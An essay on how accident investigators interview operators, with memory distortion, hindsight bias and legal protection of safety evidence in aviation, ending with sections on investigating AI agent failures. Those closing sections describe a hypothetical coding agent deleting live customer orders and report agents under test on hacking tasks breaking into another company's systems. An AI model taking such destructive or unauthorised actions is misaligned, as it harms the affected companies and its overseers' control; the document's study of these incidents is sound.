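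The second reply is a good defence of the general finding that experts often act without comparing options. Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990) add some support in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*. They used the method at command posts while a large forest fire was still burning, so the commanders had little time to forget. Recognition again predominated across the 110 decision points they studied, but for the 28% that involved organisation and negotiation, the commanders mostly described weighing several options at once. The interviews evidently don't lead people to give the same account of every decision.

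Neither reply shows that a particular officer's reason is true, and sometimes the interviewer supplies the reason. In one case, a firefighter led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water where the fire seemed to be centred. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was very hot and strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the main fire was in the basement. He said that a "sixth sense" had warned him. Klein and colleagues offered a plausible alternative, inferring that he had reacted to the mismatch between the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water. An investigation report should record the three things he noticed as his evidence and the explanation as the researchers' inference.

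The method is probably weakest for the fastest decisions. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly hard to obtain cues for decisions based on recognition, and easier when people had time to deliberate. By the officers' estimates, 132 of the 156 fireground decisions took less than a minute. Interviewers also had to suggest some of the alternatives because the officers could see none. This helps establish that another action was possible, but the record should show who suggested each one.

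Some errors involve no decision to take the action that caused the trouble. One of Plant and Stanton's pilots started the engine without realising it during his checks before take-off, when he should have been checking that the switches were off. He carried on, and when he tested the throttle, the engine surged with a loud bang. He said the crew had been too rushed. Asking why he chose to start the engine would invite him to invent a reason. The interviewer could more usefully ask what he thought he was doing, what he expected to hear and whether anything had interrupted him.

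### Use in accident inquiries

Research on real-world decisions has changed what accident investigators try to explain. In 1970 a DC-9 carrying the Marshall University football team crashed near Huntington, West Virginia, killing all 75 people on board. The NTSB had a recording of the pilots' conversation but could not determine why they had descended too low.

In June 2003 the charter fishing boat *Taki-Tooo* capsized while crossing a sandbar at Tillamook Bay, Oregon, killing the captain and ten passengers. Although it had no electronic recording, the NTSB offered an explanation of the captain's decision to cross. He had more than 26 years' experience in the area and had probably crossed in similar conditions many times. The passengers had asked for him personally. He waited at the bar for about half an hour and watched three other boats cross, the last similar in size and power to his own.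 The investigators found no sign that tiredness, illness or money had affected him. They concluded that his past successes, his view of the sea, the passengers' wishes and the other crossings had probably all influenced him.

This explanation is more useful than blaming the captain, because it identifies pressures that other captains face. But nobody could ask him what he had noticed or expected. The NTSB showed that these influences were present and consistent with the research, and it ruled out some alternatives. It could not show how much each influence had affected him, or whether he had thought about the passengers at all. The Huntington investigators had more direct evidence of what the crew were thinking, yet drew a weaker conclusion. Part of the difference between the two reports comes from the theory available to the investigators.

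Accident investigations and the research based on them can also support each other circularly. NASA researchers used NTSB accident data to identify a common error in which pilots continue with a plan despite signs that they should change it. The NTSB later cited that work to help explain why an airliner's crew tried to land in a thunderstorm at Little Rock in 1999. Investigators can use the research to learn that an error is common and what to look for, but they need evidence from the accident itself to show that this crew made it. The research also does little to explain why operators fail to notice that their understanding of a situation is out of date.

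When the operator has died, investigators can still use the method with people who faced nearly the same choice. The captains who crossed the bar before the *Taki-Tooo* could describe what they looked for in the waves and what would have made them turn back. Their answers would help establish which cues were available that morning, but not which ones the dead captain used.

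## How memory and hindsight change an operator's account

Even a skilled interviewer can recover only what the operator still remembers. By the time of a full interview, most operators have gone over the event many times, heard other people's versions of it and learned how it ended. All of this can change what they remember and how they judge it. Some operators also slant their accounts deliberately, but honest operators can make the errors described here too. The investigator also knows how the event ended, which affects how they judge the operator's account.

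### What never reaches memory

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding (perceiving something and forming a memory of it), storage (keeping the memory) and retrieval (bringing it back). Godley and Walker's training slides add the stages that follow in an accident inquiry, when the witness puts the memory into words and the investigator has to hear, remember and record them. Information can disappear or change at any of these stages.

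People often fail to notice things that happen in front of them. Wade (2017), in *Gaining best quality evidence from witnesses*, a talk to British rail accident investigators, uses the example of Kenny Conley, a Boston police officer. While chasing a suspect on foot, Conley ran past other officers who were beating a man, and he later said he had not seen it. A jury convicted him of perjury, though the courts later overturned the conviction. Researchers then had volunteers run after a man past a staged fight. Only 35% noticed the fight at night, and 56% in daylight. An operator may therefore honestly report that there was no warning even though an alarm sounded nearby.

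Stress makes this more likely. According to Godley and Walker, people who think they are about to die attend to whatever seems most important. They check fewer sources of information, and check them less often. If a pilot never looked at a gauge, no interview technique will recover the reading.

Many people overestimate how stable memories are. In a survey that Wade cites, 63% of respondents agreed that memory works like a video camera, and 48% agreed that a memory does not change after it has formed. Anyone who believes this will probably suspect a pilot of lying if the pilot's second statement differs from the first, even though ordinary remembering can cause the difference.

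### Gaps, durations and order

People tend to fill gaps in their memory with what normally happens. Godley and Walker warn that people also rearrange events into a more logical order, and that expertise can alter a memory so that the story makes sense. An experienced operator knows what normally happens, so has plenty to fill the gaps with. When a captain says "I checked the flaps", he may be describing what he has done before thousands of other take-offs. A detail specific to that day, such as a phone call halfway through the checklist, is probably better evidence that he remembers that particular check.

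Numerical estimates are especially unreliable. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, cite research suggesting that people overestimate how long complex events last. They also describe a test in which Air Force personnel, who knew in advance that they would have to judge a car's speed, gave estimates from 10 to 50 mph for a car travelling at 12 mph. In Loftus and Palmer's own first experiment, students watched films that included four staged crashes at known speeds. The students' average estimates barely indicated which crashes were faster. They were 37.7 mph for the crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for the two at 40 mph.

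An operator's estimate of "about a minute" is an impression until an investigator can check it against a clock. Mistakes about the order of events can matter even more. A nurse who changed a setting could have been responding to an alarm only if the alarm sounded first. If she has since concluded that the alarm prompted her to act, she may sincerely remember hearing it first, even if it sounded afterwards.

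### How later information enters a memory

Post-event information is anything a witness learns after an event that can enter their memory of it. It can come from a news report, a colleague or an investigator's question. Loftus and Palmer found that changing only the verb in a question changed people's estimates of speed. They asked 45 students how fast the cars in seven filmed accidents had been going. The estimates averaged 40.8 mph when the question used "smashed into each other", 34.0 mph with "hit" and 31.8 mph with "contacted".

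Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment to test whether the verb changed students' memory of the crash or only their answers. A student hesitating between 30 and 40 mph, for example, could have taken "smashed" as a hint to choose the higher number. They showed 150 other students a single film, then asked a third of them the "smashed" question, a third the "hit" question and a third nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students, "Did you see any broken glass?" The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group not asked about speed. Among students who had given similar speed estimates, those in the "smashed" group were still more likely to report glass.

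Loftus and Palmer propose that information from the event and from the question merges into one memory, and the person can't tell which parts came from which source. In the "smashed" group, 34 of the 50 students still correctly said that they had seen no glass. But broken glass is what one would expect in a violent crash, and false additions like this are hard for an investigator to spot because they fit the rest of the story.

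Witnesses may not be able to fully set aside what they learn after an event, even when asked to. In four experiments, Gales, McCarthy and colleagues warned participants that a written account of an event might contain misleading suggestions, and asked them to report both what they had seen and what the account had mentioned. Even so, participants remembered fewer of the original details on points where the account had misled them, and they sometimes reported a suggestion as something they had seen. An investigator should still ask a pilot to separate what he saw from what he has since read, but the separation will be imperfect.

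### The film of the Amsterdam crash

On 4 October 1992 an El Al Boeing 747 cargo aircraft crashed into apartment buildings in Amsterdam. Television showed the aftermath for days, but nobody had filmed the crash itself. Crombag, Wagenaar and van Koppen (1996), in *Crashing memories and the problem of 'source monitoring'*, asked Dutch people whether they had seen the film of the crash. Patihis and Loftus (2016), in *Crashing Memory 2.0*, report that 55% said yes in the first study and 66% in the second. Many also described what the nonexistent film showed.

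The usual explanation is that people combined the suggestion that a film existed with real images of the burning buildings, and took the result for a memory. If so, people who saw more real coverage should make more false reports. Ost, Granhag and colleagues tested this in *Familiarity breeds distortion*, after the bombing of a London bus in July 2005. Three months after the attack, 40% of British participants and 16% of Swedish participants said they had seen security-camera footage of the explosion, and 28% and 6% said they had seen a computer reconstruction of it. Television had shown neither. This matters for operators because they are likely to follow coverage of their own accident closely, and may see real animations of it before their full interview.

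However, the 55% in the Amsterdam study is a rate of false reports, and the rate of false memories was probably lower. The wording of the question accounts for part of the difference. *'Of course I remember seeing that film'* (2006) asked 120 people about the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, which nobody had filmed. When asked neutrally whether there was a film, 27% reported seeing one and 6% gave false details. When the question referred to "the amateur film", these figures rose to 63% and 33%.

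Some people also say yes without remembering anything. In *What's behind crashing memories*, Smeets, Telgen and colleagues asked 88 people about the same assassination, and two-thirds reported seeing the footage. After learning that none existed, most of them said they had not fully understood the question, and only 10% maintained that they had truly remembered the footage. Embarrassment may have lowered the 10% figure, but the London study supports the same conclusion. Of the 34 British participants who claimed to have seen footage that did not exist, only 12 would say definitely whether the bus had been moving.

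An operator who says "I saw the warning light" in a signed statement to an accident inquiry may remember seeing it, or may only believe that it must have been on. The interviewer can sometimes tell which by asking where the light was and what the operator was doing when it came on. But a belief can also acquire such details if the operator is asked for them often enough.

A suggestive question can also distort what people say in a later interview. Patihis and Loftus gave 202 students a questionnaire that referred to nonexistent footage of United Airlines Flight 93 crashing on 11 September 2001. A third of them said they had seen it and gave at least one false detail. About 40 minutes later, a researcher interviewed them and 95 other students face to face. The interviewer made clear which crash the questions were about, and also told them that the footage existed. Only 13% of the whole group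 described a detailed false memory, but those who had completed the suggestive questionnaire were more likely to do so. A suggestive question on a company's incident form, filled in on the night of an accident, could influence the official interview in the same way.

### Witnesses who talk to each other

Other people's remarks can also make false reports more likely, an effect psychologists call memory conformity. Patihis and Loftus describe a study by Granhag, Strömwall and Billings (2003), which asked people whether they had seen film of a well-known ferry sinking, although no such film existed. 55% said they had seen it, and about 30% gave a false detail. Participants who overheard misleading comments from a peer were more likely to make a false report, and a later experiment with a different news event found the same effect.

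Two pilots discussing their own accident have more reason to believe each other than strangers in a study do, because each knows the other was there, and one may have been watching an instrument that the other ignored. Their conversation may well correct mistakes, but it can also lead both pilots to report what only one of them remembers. Wade advises asking witnesses before the interview what they have learned from colleagues, other witnesses and social media.

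### What confidence is worth

Confidence is a poor guide to which of two people is giving the more accurate account. Godley and Walker say that some people are more confident than others, so an investigator can learn almost nothing from how confident a stranger seems. In the London study, people who claimed to have seen footage rated their certainty on a seven-point scale. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the real film of the aftermath and the two films that didn't exist. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest difference.

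Confidence is more useful for comparing statements by the same person. If a driver is certain that the signal was yellow but unsure whether he sounded the horn, the statement about the signal is more likely to be right. Investigators should therefore record confidence separately for each important point, and as early as possible. According to Godley and Walker, recalling details probably makes people more confident in them, even when the details are wrong. A driver who has told the story to his manager, his union and his family may sound more certain at the official interview only because he has repeated it.

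Godley and Walker regard detail about a visual scene as a sign of reliability, but not detail in general, and certainly not a neat sequence of events. An operator's description of what was on the screen may therefore deserve more trust than an equally detailed explanation of how one event led to another.

### Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once people know an outcome, to judge it more foreseeable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, including a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read a version that left out how the war ended. Others read a version with a final sentence announcing one of four outcomes, such as a British victory or a stalemate. Everyone then estimated how likely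 each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

Fischhoff found that 20 students who did not know the outcome put the probability of a British victory at 33.8% on average. Among 20 others who had read that the British won, the average was 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and in every one, students who had read an outcome rated it as more likely than those who had not. Fischhoff assigned the endings at random, and three of every four were false, so the students can't have been drawing on real knowledge of what happened.

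The announced outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who were told no outcome rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28 out of 7, while those who were told the British had won rated it at 5.78. Similarly, after an engine fails, a remark in the maintenance log about a slight vibration three weeks earlier can look like a warning, although nobody reading it at the time had much reason to single it out.

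Fischhoff then tested whether people could undo the effect. In the second experiment, 80 students read an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the third, 94 students guessed how other students had answered, and most of the 94 read an outcome that the other students had not known. Neither task reduced the effect much.

| What students who had read an outcome estimated | Average increase in its probability |
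|---|---|
| How likely it had been | 10.8 percentage points |
| How likely they would have thought it without knowing | 9.2 percentage points |
| How likely other students, who did not know, had thought it | 8.7 percentage points |

The last two averages were slightly lower than the first, but the differences were not statistically significant. Fischhoff concluded that people are either unaware of how knowing the outcome has changed their judgement or unable to undo the change. He suggested that they immediately combine the outcome with everything else they know about the event. Working back from the outcome may hide the other ways things could have gone, much as solving a maze backwards hides the wrong turnings.

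Learning an outcome can also be a good reason to change one's mind. Someone who had seen four wars just like this one, with two Gurkha victories, could reasonably raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after a third. An accident can show that a hazard was greater than anyone thought, but it is a mistake to assume that the operator should have known this beforehand.

### How large the bias is, and whether warnings help

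In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled its apparent odds on average. At that rate, an outcome that had seemed to have a one-in-five chance would seem to have a one-in-three chance afterwards. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Most accidents seem very unlikely beforehand, so judgements about them may shift more, although none of Fischhoff's outcomes was nearly as improbable as an airliner crash.

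Later reviews found a more modest effect. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) analysed 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, which is close to the earlier result on a different scale. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge questions, and the later one compared these with real events and case histories, which are closer to what investigators judge.

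FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists one successful and two failed attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded, finding an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, though pooling all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed attempt, a 2024 study by Pinto, reports its result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two may share data. The bias is well established across the wider literature, but its size varies too much for an investigator to correct for it by a standard amount.

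Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Guilbault and colleagues had already found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies. An accident report's statement that its investigators guarded against hindsight therefore gives little assurance that they succeeded.

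Fischhoff thinks that helping people reconstruct the earlier point of view might work better. *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, by Wu, Shimojo and colleagues, supports this, although its task was far simpler than an accident inquiry. People who had seen clear versions of blurred photographs judged how well others could tell whether the blurred ones contained a person. Their bias shrank when they could see where those others had looked. Another approach is to imagine other ways the event could have ended, but *Metacognitive Experiences and Human Judgment* argues that the bias depends partly on how easily alternatives come to mind. Asking an investigator for one or two plausible alternatives may therefore work better than asking for ten, because struggling to think of ten could make the real outcome seem inevitable.

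### How hindsight enters an inquiry twice

The bias first affects the operator's account. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same students tried to remember their estimates. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An engineer who says "I had a bad feeling about that update" may be misremembering in the same way. A message expressing that doubt before the failure would be much stronger evidence.

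Some operators will remember less doubt than they felt, since doubt makes them look worse, but hindsight can also make people blame themselves unfairly. In the experiments in *Hindsight Bias in Depression*, participants imagined everyday situations that ended well or badly. Those with more symptoms of depression found the bad endings more foreseeable and remembered their expectations as more negative than they had been. Seda and colleagues found no such link, but they used neutral outcomes that had nothing to do with the participants. A distressed nurse who says "I should have known" may be expressing grief, and investigators should not treat the remark as an especially credible admission just because it counts against her.

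The investigator then judges the account with the same knowledge of the outcome, much like the students in Fischhoff's third experiment, who tried to work out what people who didn't know the outcome had thought. Students in that experiment who had read an outcome also gave more reasons for their estimates than uninformed students had in the first experiment. An investigator who easily finds reasons for a judgment may therefore still be influenced by hindsight.

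The two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose an investigator knows a pump failed from overheating, and so asks the operator about the temperature gauge. The question gives the gauge an importance it may not have had that day. The operator, who also knows why the pump failed, now seems to remember the needle looking high. The investigator concludes that the operator saw the warning and ignored it, without realising that the question may have created the memory.

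### Rebuilding what the operator could see

Local rationality is the working assumption that an action made sense to the person given what they knew, wanted and attended to at the time. It draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people make reasonable choices within the limits of their information and their ability to process it. David Woods, Sidney Dekker and other safety researchers applied this idea to accidents. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues' warning that reviewers who know the outcome oversimplify the operator's problem and miss its uncertainties and competing demands.

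Premium on Safety (2022), a magazine for pilots, advises readers to replace "What were they thinking?" with "Why were they thinking that?" To answer the second question, the investigator divides the event into moments at which the operator acted or could have acted. For each moment, the investigator records what the equipment showed and what a person in that position could hear, feel or smell, and separately records what the operator actually took in, with the evidence for it. The investigator also records what the operator was trying to achieve, what else needed attention, and which explanations would have fitted all this, including those that later proved wrong. The entries exclude anything learned after that moment.

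An investigator should list the available signs as completely as possible. If the list includes only the two gauges that turned out to matter, they will look impossible to miss, even though they were among forty. According to the commentary on Fischhoff's paper, even people who try to understand the operator's situation can overestimate how noticeable the important information was.

At Kegworth, the pilots' first entry would include the vibration, the burning smell and all the engine instruments, but not the broken fan blade. Entries for the moments after they closed the right throttle would record that the shuddering had stopped. This fitted a faulty right engine, but it also fitted a left engine that had recovered for another reason, although the second possibility was much less obvious. The flames, which the pilots never heard about, would go in a separate note. A reader can then see why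 the crew became more confident in a mistake and where checking the instruments again could have exposed it.

Fischhoff's method suggests a way to test such a reconstruction. The investigator gives the entries up to a certain moment to several qualified colleagues who don't know the outcome, and asks what they think is happening and what they would do. If most choose the operator's action, the situation probably explains much of what the operator did. This test is hard to arrange after a famous accident, because every qualified colleague knows the outcome. Changing the names and the aircraft type may help, but colleagues would probably soon recognize the accident.

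### Does local rationality excuse everything?

A critic can object that the assumption is impossible to refute. For any action, however reckless, an investigator can imagine beliefs and goals that would make it sensible. An operator who ignored an alarm may have thought it was false, and one who skipped a check may have thought someone else had done it. An investigator who reasons this way might never find anyone at fault or discover that the explanation is wrong.

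Defenders reply that explaining an action is different from approving it. Suppose a technician disabled an alarm to go home early. The inquiry should say plainly that his action made sense given his goal, but an employer can still judge that the goal did not justify the risk. Assuming that he had some reason only keeps the investigator from stopping at "carelessness", which would not reveal whether other technicians have the same incentive. Fischhoff adds that blaming people for surprises bound to occur in fallible systems is self-defeating as well as unfair if nobody improves the system.

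This reply answers the charge of excusing people better than the charge that the assumption can't be refuted. The assumption is a rule for searching, and no single case could disprove it, but a particular reconstruction can be tested if the investigator states what else should be true if it is right. If the operator thought the alarm was false, he might have told a colleague, reported it as faulty or ignored it on earlier shifts. If he did none of these things, and colleagues who see the same entries say they would have stopped work, the explanation is doubtful. An investigator who finds no evidence for any belief that would explain the action should report that the reason is unknown. Reporting "It made sense to him at the time" as a finding would only restate the starting assumption.

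### Reading a model's transcript after the outcome is known

Hindsight can mislead someone reading an AI model's transcript after a failure, just as it can mislead an accident investigator. Suppose the coding agent that deleted the customer orders had written, forty steps earlier, "This table might be in use, but it looks empty." A reader who knows about the lost orders will probably see a warning that the agent ignored, but someone reading the same line during an ordinary session might not pause over it. An investigator can test how strong a signal the remark was by checking how often similar remarks appear in sessions that ended harmlessly. If agents make such remarks in one of every three sessions, the remark alone gave a supervisor little reason to intervene.

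For a model, the investigator again starts by establishing what was available at each step, which means the text in its context. If a file contained a warning about live data but the agent never opened it, the warning was unavailable to the agent, as the flames were to the pilots at Kegworth. When the software has shortened a long session, the investigator needs the shortened version the model was working from, because the full log may contain instructions that had dropped out. A complete record of the context is more exact than any reconstruction of what a pilot could see, but it doesn't show which parts of the text affected the model's action.

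Blind reading is also easier to arrange with an agent's transcript than after an air crash. One person cuts the transcript just before the deletion and mixes it with transcripts from harmless sessions, cut just before similar actions. Other readers, who don't know which session failed, mark any point where they would have stopped the agent. If they stop the harmless sessions just as often, the failure was much less foreseeable than it looks. A second AI model can do some of this reading, but only if its instructions and the file names don't reveal the outcome.

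Readers can invent a sensible reason for a model's action as easily as for a person's, and they may also attribute human motives to the model without evidence from the transcript. They should therefore write down their proposed reason, and what they would expect to see if it were wrong, before they read the model's own explanation. Somebody has usually told the model what went wrong before it gives that explanation.

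## Blame, legal risk and self-protection in accounts of an accident

An operator who remembers an accident well may still not describe it fully, because the account could lead to the loss of a licence or job, or help convict them of a crime. Investigators need the account to prevent future accidents, so aviation law limits its use for other purposes. Those limits have exceptions, which the operator's lawyer will know, so a frightened operator may still hold back.

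### What fear does to an account

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, warns in its *Manual on Protection of Safety Information* (2016) that people may refuse to help investigators if their evidence is used in criminal, civil or disciplinary proceedings. Even before an accident, crews who don't trust that cockpit recordings will be protected may speak less freely while flying, which gives investigators a less informative recording and may make the flight less safe.

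Most operators answer questions, but carefully. Suppose a maintenance engineer signed for the inspection of a fuel pipe that later leaked. "I don't recall" is his safest answer, because nobody can easily prove that he remembers. If the engineer describes the rest of the shift in detail but not the ten minutes around the inspection, an investigator may become suspicious. But people often forget routine inspections, so the gap alone is poor evidence that he is hiding something.

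An operator who worked on a pipe may read out a statement prepared with a lawyer: "I carried out the task in accordance with the manual." This could be true, but it asserts compliance without describing what he did. The investigator can ask which tool he used, where he stood and how he could see the far side of the pipe. If a colleague's statement contains the same sentence, the two probably prepared together, so the match adds little support.

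The engineer might also say that his supervisor rushed him. Both men could avoid blame by lying about this. But an investigator who dismisses the claim as an excuse could miss the pressure that caused the accident, so it is better to treat it as a lead and check it against rosters, messages and earlier complaints.

An interviewer's reassurance helps only if it is accurate. Under nearly all the rules described below, it would be false to promise that a statement can never be used against the person who made it.

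### What Annex 13 protects

Internationally, ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024) requires states to keep safety investigations separate from proceedings to apportion blame or liability. States may not release cockpit voice recordings, statements to investigators, medical information or draft reports for purposes other than safety investigation unless a designated national authority decides, under a balancing test, that disclosure matters more than the likely harm to current and future investigations.

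The rules protect a cockpit recording no matter who holds it, but they protect a statement only in the investigators' files. Police can still interview the same pilot themselves. The ICAO manual says that flight recorder data, such as speed and engine settings, has no such protection after an accident.

The published final report is also outside the balancing test. ICAO recommends that states keep the report's analysis and conclusions out of proceedings about blame but let courts use its facts, partly because investigators sometimes rely on hypotheses and a "causal factor" in a safety report differs from a cause in law. Not every country has made this law. The manual cites *Rogers v Hoyle* (2013), in which the English High Court admitted an accident report as evidence in a civil claim over a fatal crash.

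Annex 13 depends on national laws that many countries have been slow to pass. ICAO slides published by SKYbrary (2020) put worldwide implementation of laws against disclosing cockpit recordings at 48.91%. *Protection of all cockpit recordings*, a statement from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, criticises Annex 13 for not defining "cockpit voice recordings", which leaves each state to decide which recordings count. ICAO amended the annex in March 2026, mainly to deal with conflicts of interest and access to evidence, but says the changes will apply only from November 2028.

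### European rules on statements and reports

Regulation 996/2010 of the European Union (2010), on accident investigations, reserves witness statements, records that identify witnesses, investigators' notes and cockpit recordings for safety investigations. A court or other competent authority can still order disclosure after a balancing test, but only of the data strictly necessary.

The regulation also lets the investigator in charge require witnesses to provide information. An operator may therefore have to give evidence with no guarantee that it will be kept from prosecutors. ICAO's manual classifies compelled evidence as highly sensitive because obtaining it may conflict with the right not to incriminate oneself.

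European Union Regulation 376/2014 (2014) covers the reports that aviation staff file about safety incidents. Authorities and employers may not use these reports to attribute blame or liability. If an authority learns of an inadvertent violation only because someone reported it, the authority must not bring proceedings, subject to national criminal law. Employers may not penalise the reporter or other people named in a report on the basis of what the reporter told them.

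These protections against proceedings and penalties end if there was wilful misconduct. They also end if a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk", combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Protection also depends on the source of the information, and an employer who learns of the same mistake from a passenger's video isn't relying on the report. Member states may adopt stronger protections, including in criminal cases, so an interviewer needs to know the national law as well as the regulation.

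### American rules and the Aviation Safety Reporting System

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code bars litigants from using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages. The ban does not mention criminal cases. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) defines the barred report as only the one containing the Board's determinations, including the probable cause. An article by the law firm Alan Armstrong Law quotes the same regulation as saying that no statute keeps the investigators' separate factual reports out of litigation.

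Parties can still dispute the boundary. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*. One side argued that factual information from an NTSB investigation was admissible, but the court struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

In the United States, cockpit recordings have stronger legal protection than witness interviews. A party to a lawsuit can obtain a recording only if a judge reviews it privately and decides that a fair trial requires it, and the judge must then restrict who hears it. But *49 USC 1114* requires the NTSB to give the public copies of the records it receives, with some exceptions, so a pilot's interview that European investigators would normally keep confidential may become public in the United States.

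The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which dates from 1976, encourages pilots, controllers and others to report problems before an accident happens. They send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator, the FAA, may not use a report against the person who filed it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it still waives the fine or licence suspension as long as the violation was inadvertent, the person reported it within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by them in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes on reports of those with the names attached, so a pilot who has just crashed cannot use the system to report the accident confidentially.

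### What happens when prosecutors use safety evidence

In June 1995 an Ansett New Zealand airliner hit a hillside on its approach to Palmerston North, killing four people. The police wanted the cockpit voice recording for a criminal inquiry. The pilots' union went to court to stop them, relying partly on Annex 13, but in 1997 the Court of Appeal ruled that the police could obtain the recording. Prosecutors charged the captain with manslaughter, and a jury acquitted him in 2001.

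Other New Zealand pilots reportedly responded to the prosecution by disabling the recorders on their aircraft. If so, the prosecution deprived investigators of evidence about unrelated flights. In 1999, Parliament restricted the use of cockpit recordings in court.

The number of reports people file also seems to depend on their risk of punishment. After Denmark introduced confidential, non-punitive reporting for aviation in 2001, its air traffic control provider received about 980 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. In the Netherlands, controllers reportedly filed about half as many reports after prosecutors charged three of them over a near-collision at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1998.

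These comparisons have no control group, and the Danish law also made reporting compulsory, so we can't attribute the whole increase to legal protection. The comparisons also measure how many reports people filed, not how candid the reports were. They support the view that punishment discourages people from reporting near misses, but they don't show that a legally protected pilot gives a more truthful interview after a fatal crash. That seems likely, though the pilot would still have a reputation and a conscience to protect.

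### The dispute over just culture

Just culture is the principle that organisations should not punish people for honest mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but should not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. Its supporters argue that punishing one operator leaves causes such as a confusing display or an unworkable roster in place, and discourages others from speaking up. They add that candour benefits future passengers, who are not represented in court.

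Bereaved families can reasonably object that this benefit leaves them worse off. They may want a public judgment on who was responsible, which safety investigations are designed not to give. Confidential statements can look like concealment, especially when an airline and its regulator both have something to hide. It is also fair to ask why a pilot who makes a fatal mistake should have protections that a lorry driver lacks.

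Supporters usually reply that the rules protect the statement, not the person who made it. ICAO says in its manual that protection is not meant to prevent the administration of justice, and prosecutors remain free to gather their own evidence. This is a good answer where police have the time and expertise to run a separate inquiry, but it is less convincing where only the safety investigators understand the wreckage.

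Both sides also have to decide who judges whether a mistake was honest. People judging whether there was an "obvious risk" are prone to hindsight bias, because they know that the risk led to harm. If employers decide, a company may call an honest mistake reckless to distract from its own rostering, or excuse reckless conduct to avoid a scandal.

The law gives families information more readily than accountability. Regulation 996/2010 allows investigators to inform victims and relatives about the facts and progress of an investigation, and requires them to tell families before telling the public. ICAO's 2026 amendment includes guidance on communicating with families, but neither it nor the regulation allows families to read what the pilot said.

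The case for confidentiality is strongest for what people tell investigators after an accident, because they could have stayed silent. It is much weaker for training records, maintenance logs and managers' emails written before it. These exist whether or not anyone cooperates with the inquiry, so using them in court discourages candour less. A rule that protects the pilot's interview but gives families access to the airline's records would meet many of the families' objections, though not the wish to see an individual held responsible for a death.

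### Developers as interested witnesses

When an AI model fails, the people who built and ran it also have a stake in how the failure is explained. The engineer who explains it may have written the monitoring that missed it, and the company may face lawsuits and lose customers. "The model misread its instructions" and "we ignored three alerts" can both be true of the same incident, but the company has a reason to emphasise the first.

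In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. Their August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their terms of access in unusual detail.

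OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. OpenAI asked for one of the seven, whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a reasonable question, because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. Its answer could also place some of the responsibility on the people outside OpenAI who had built the benchmark.

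OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, so readers sometimes have to judge an agent's stated reason from a paraphrase.

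Wijk and colleagues limited the damage by marking the paraphrases and agreeing with OpenAI on wording to describe redactions. They state at the front of the report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. This assurance is valuable because it comes from people who saw the unredacted material, although outsiders can't check it.

The investigators were under a less visible pressure of their own. They write in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew their work "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. This affected judgement calls they made during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment, though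 OpenAI gave it free use of OpenAI models worth roughly $400,000.

The footnote is commendably candid, but it also weakens the report as evidence about OpenAI's conduct. Readers can sometimes see where text was redacted, but they can't see what an investigator softened or left out. The concern resembles the one behind Annex 13, that people who fear the consequences of disclosure will stop cooperating. In aviation, however, the law gives investigators access to the evidence, so they don't need to be invited to investigate the next crash.

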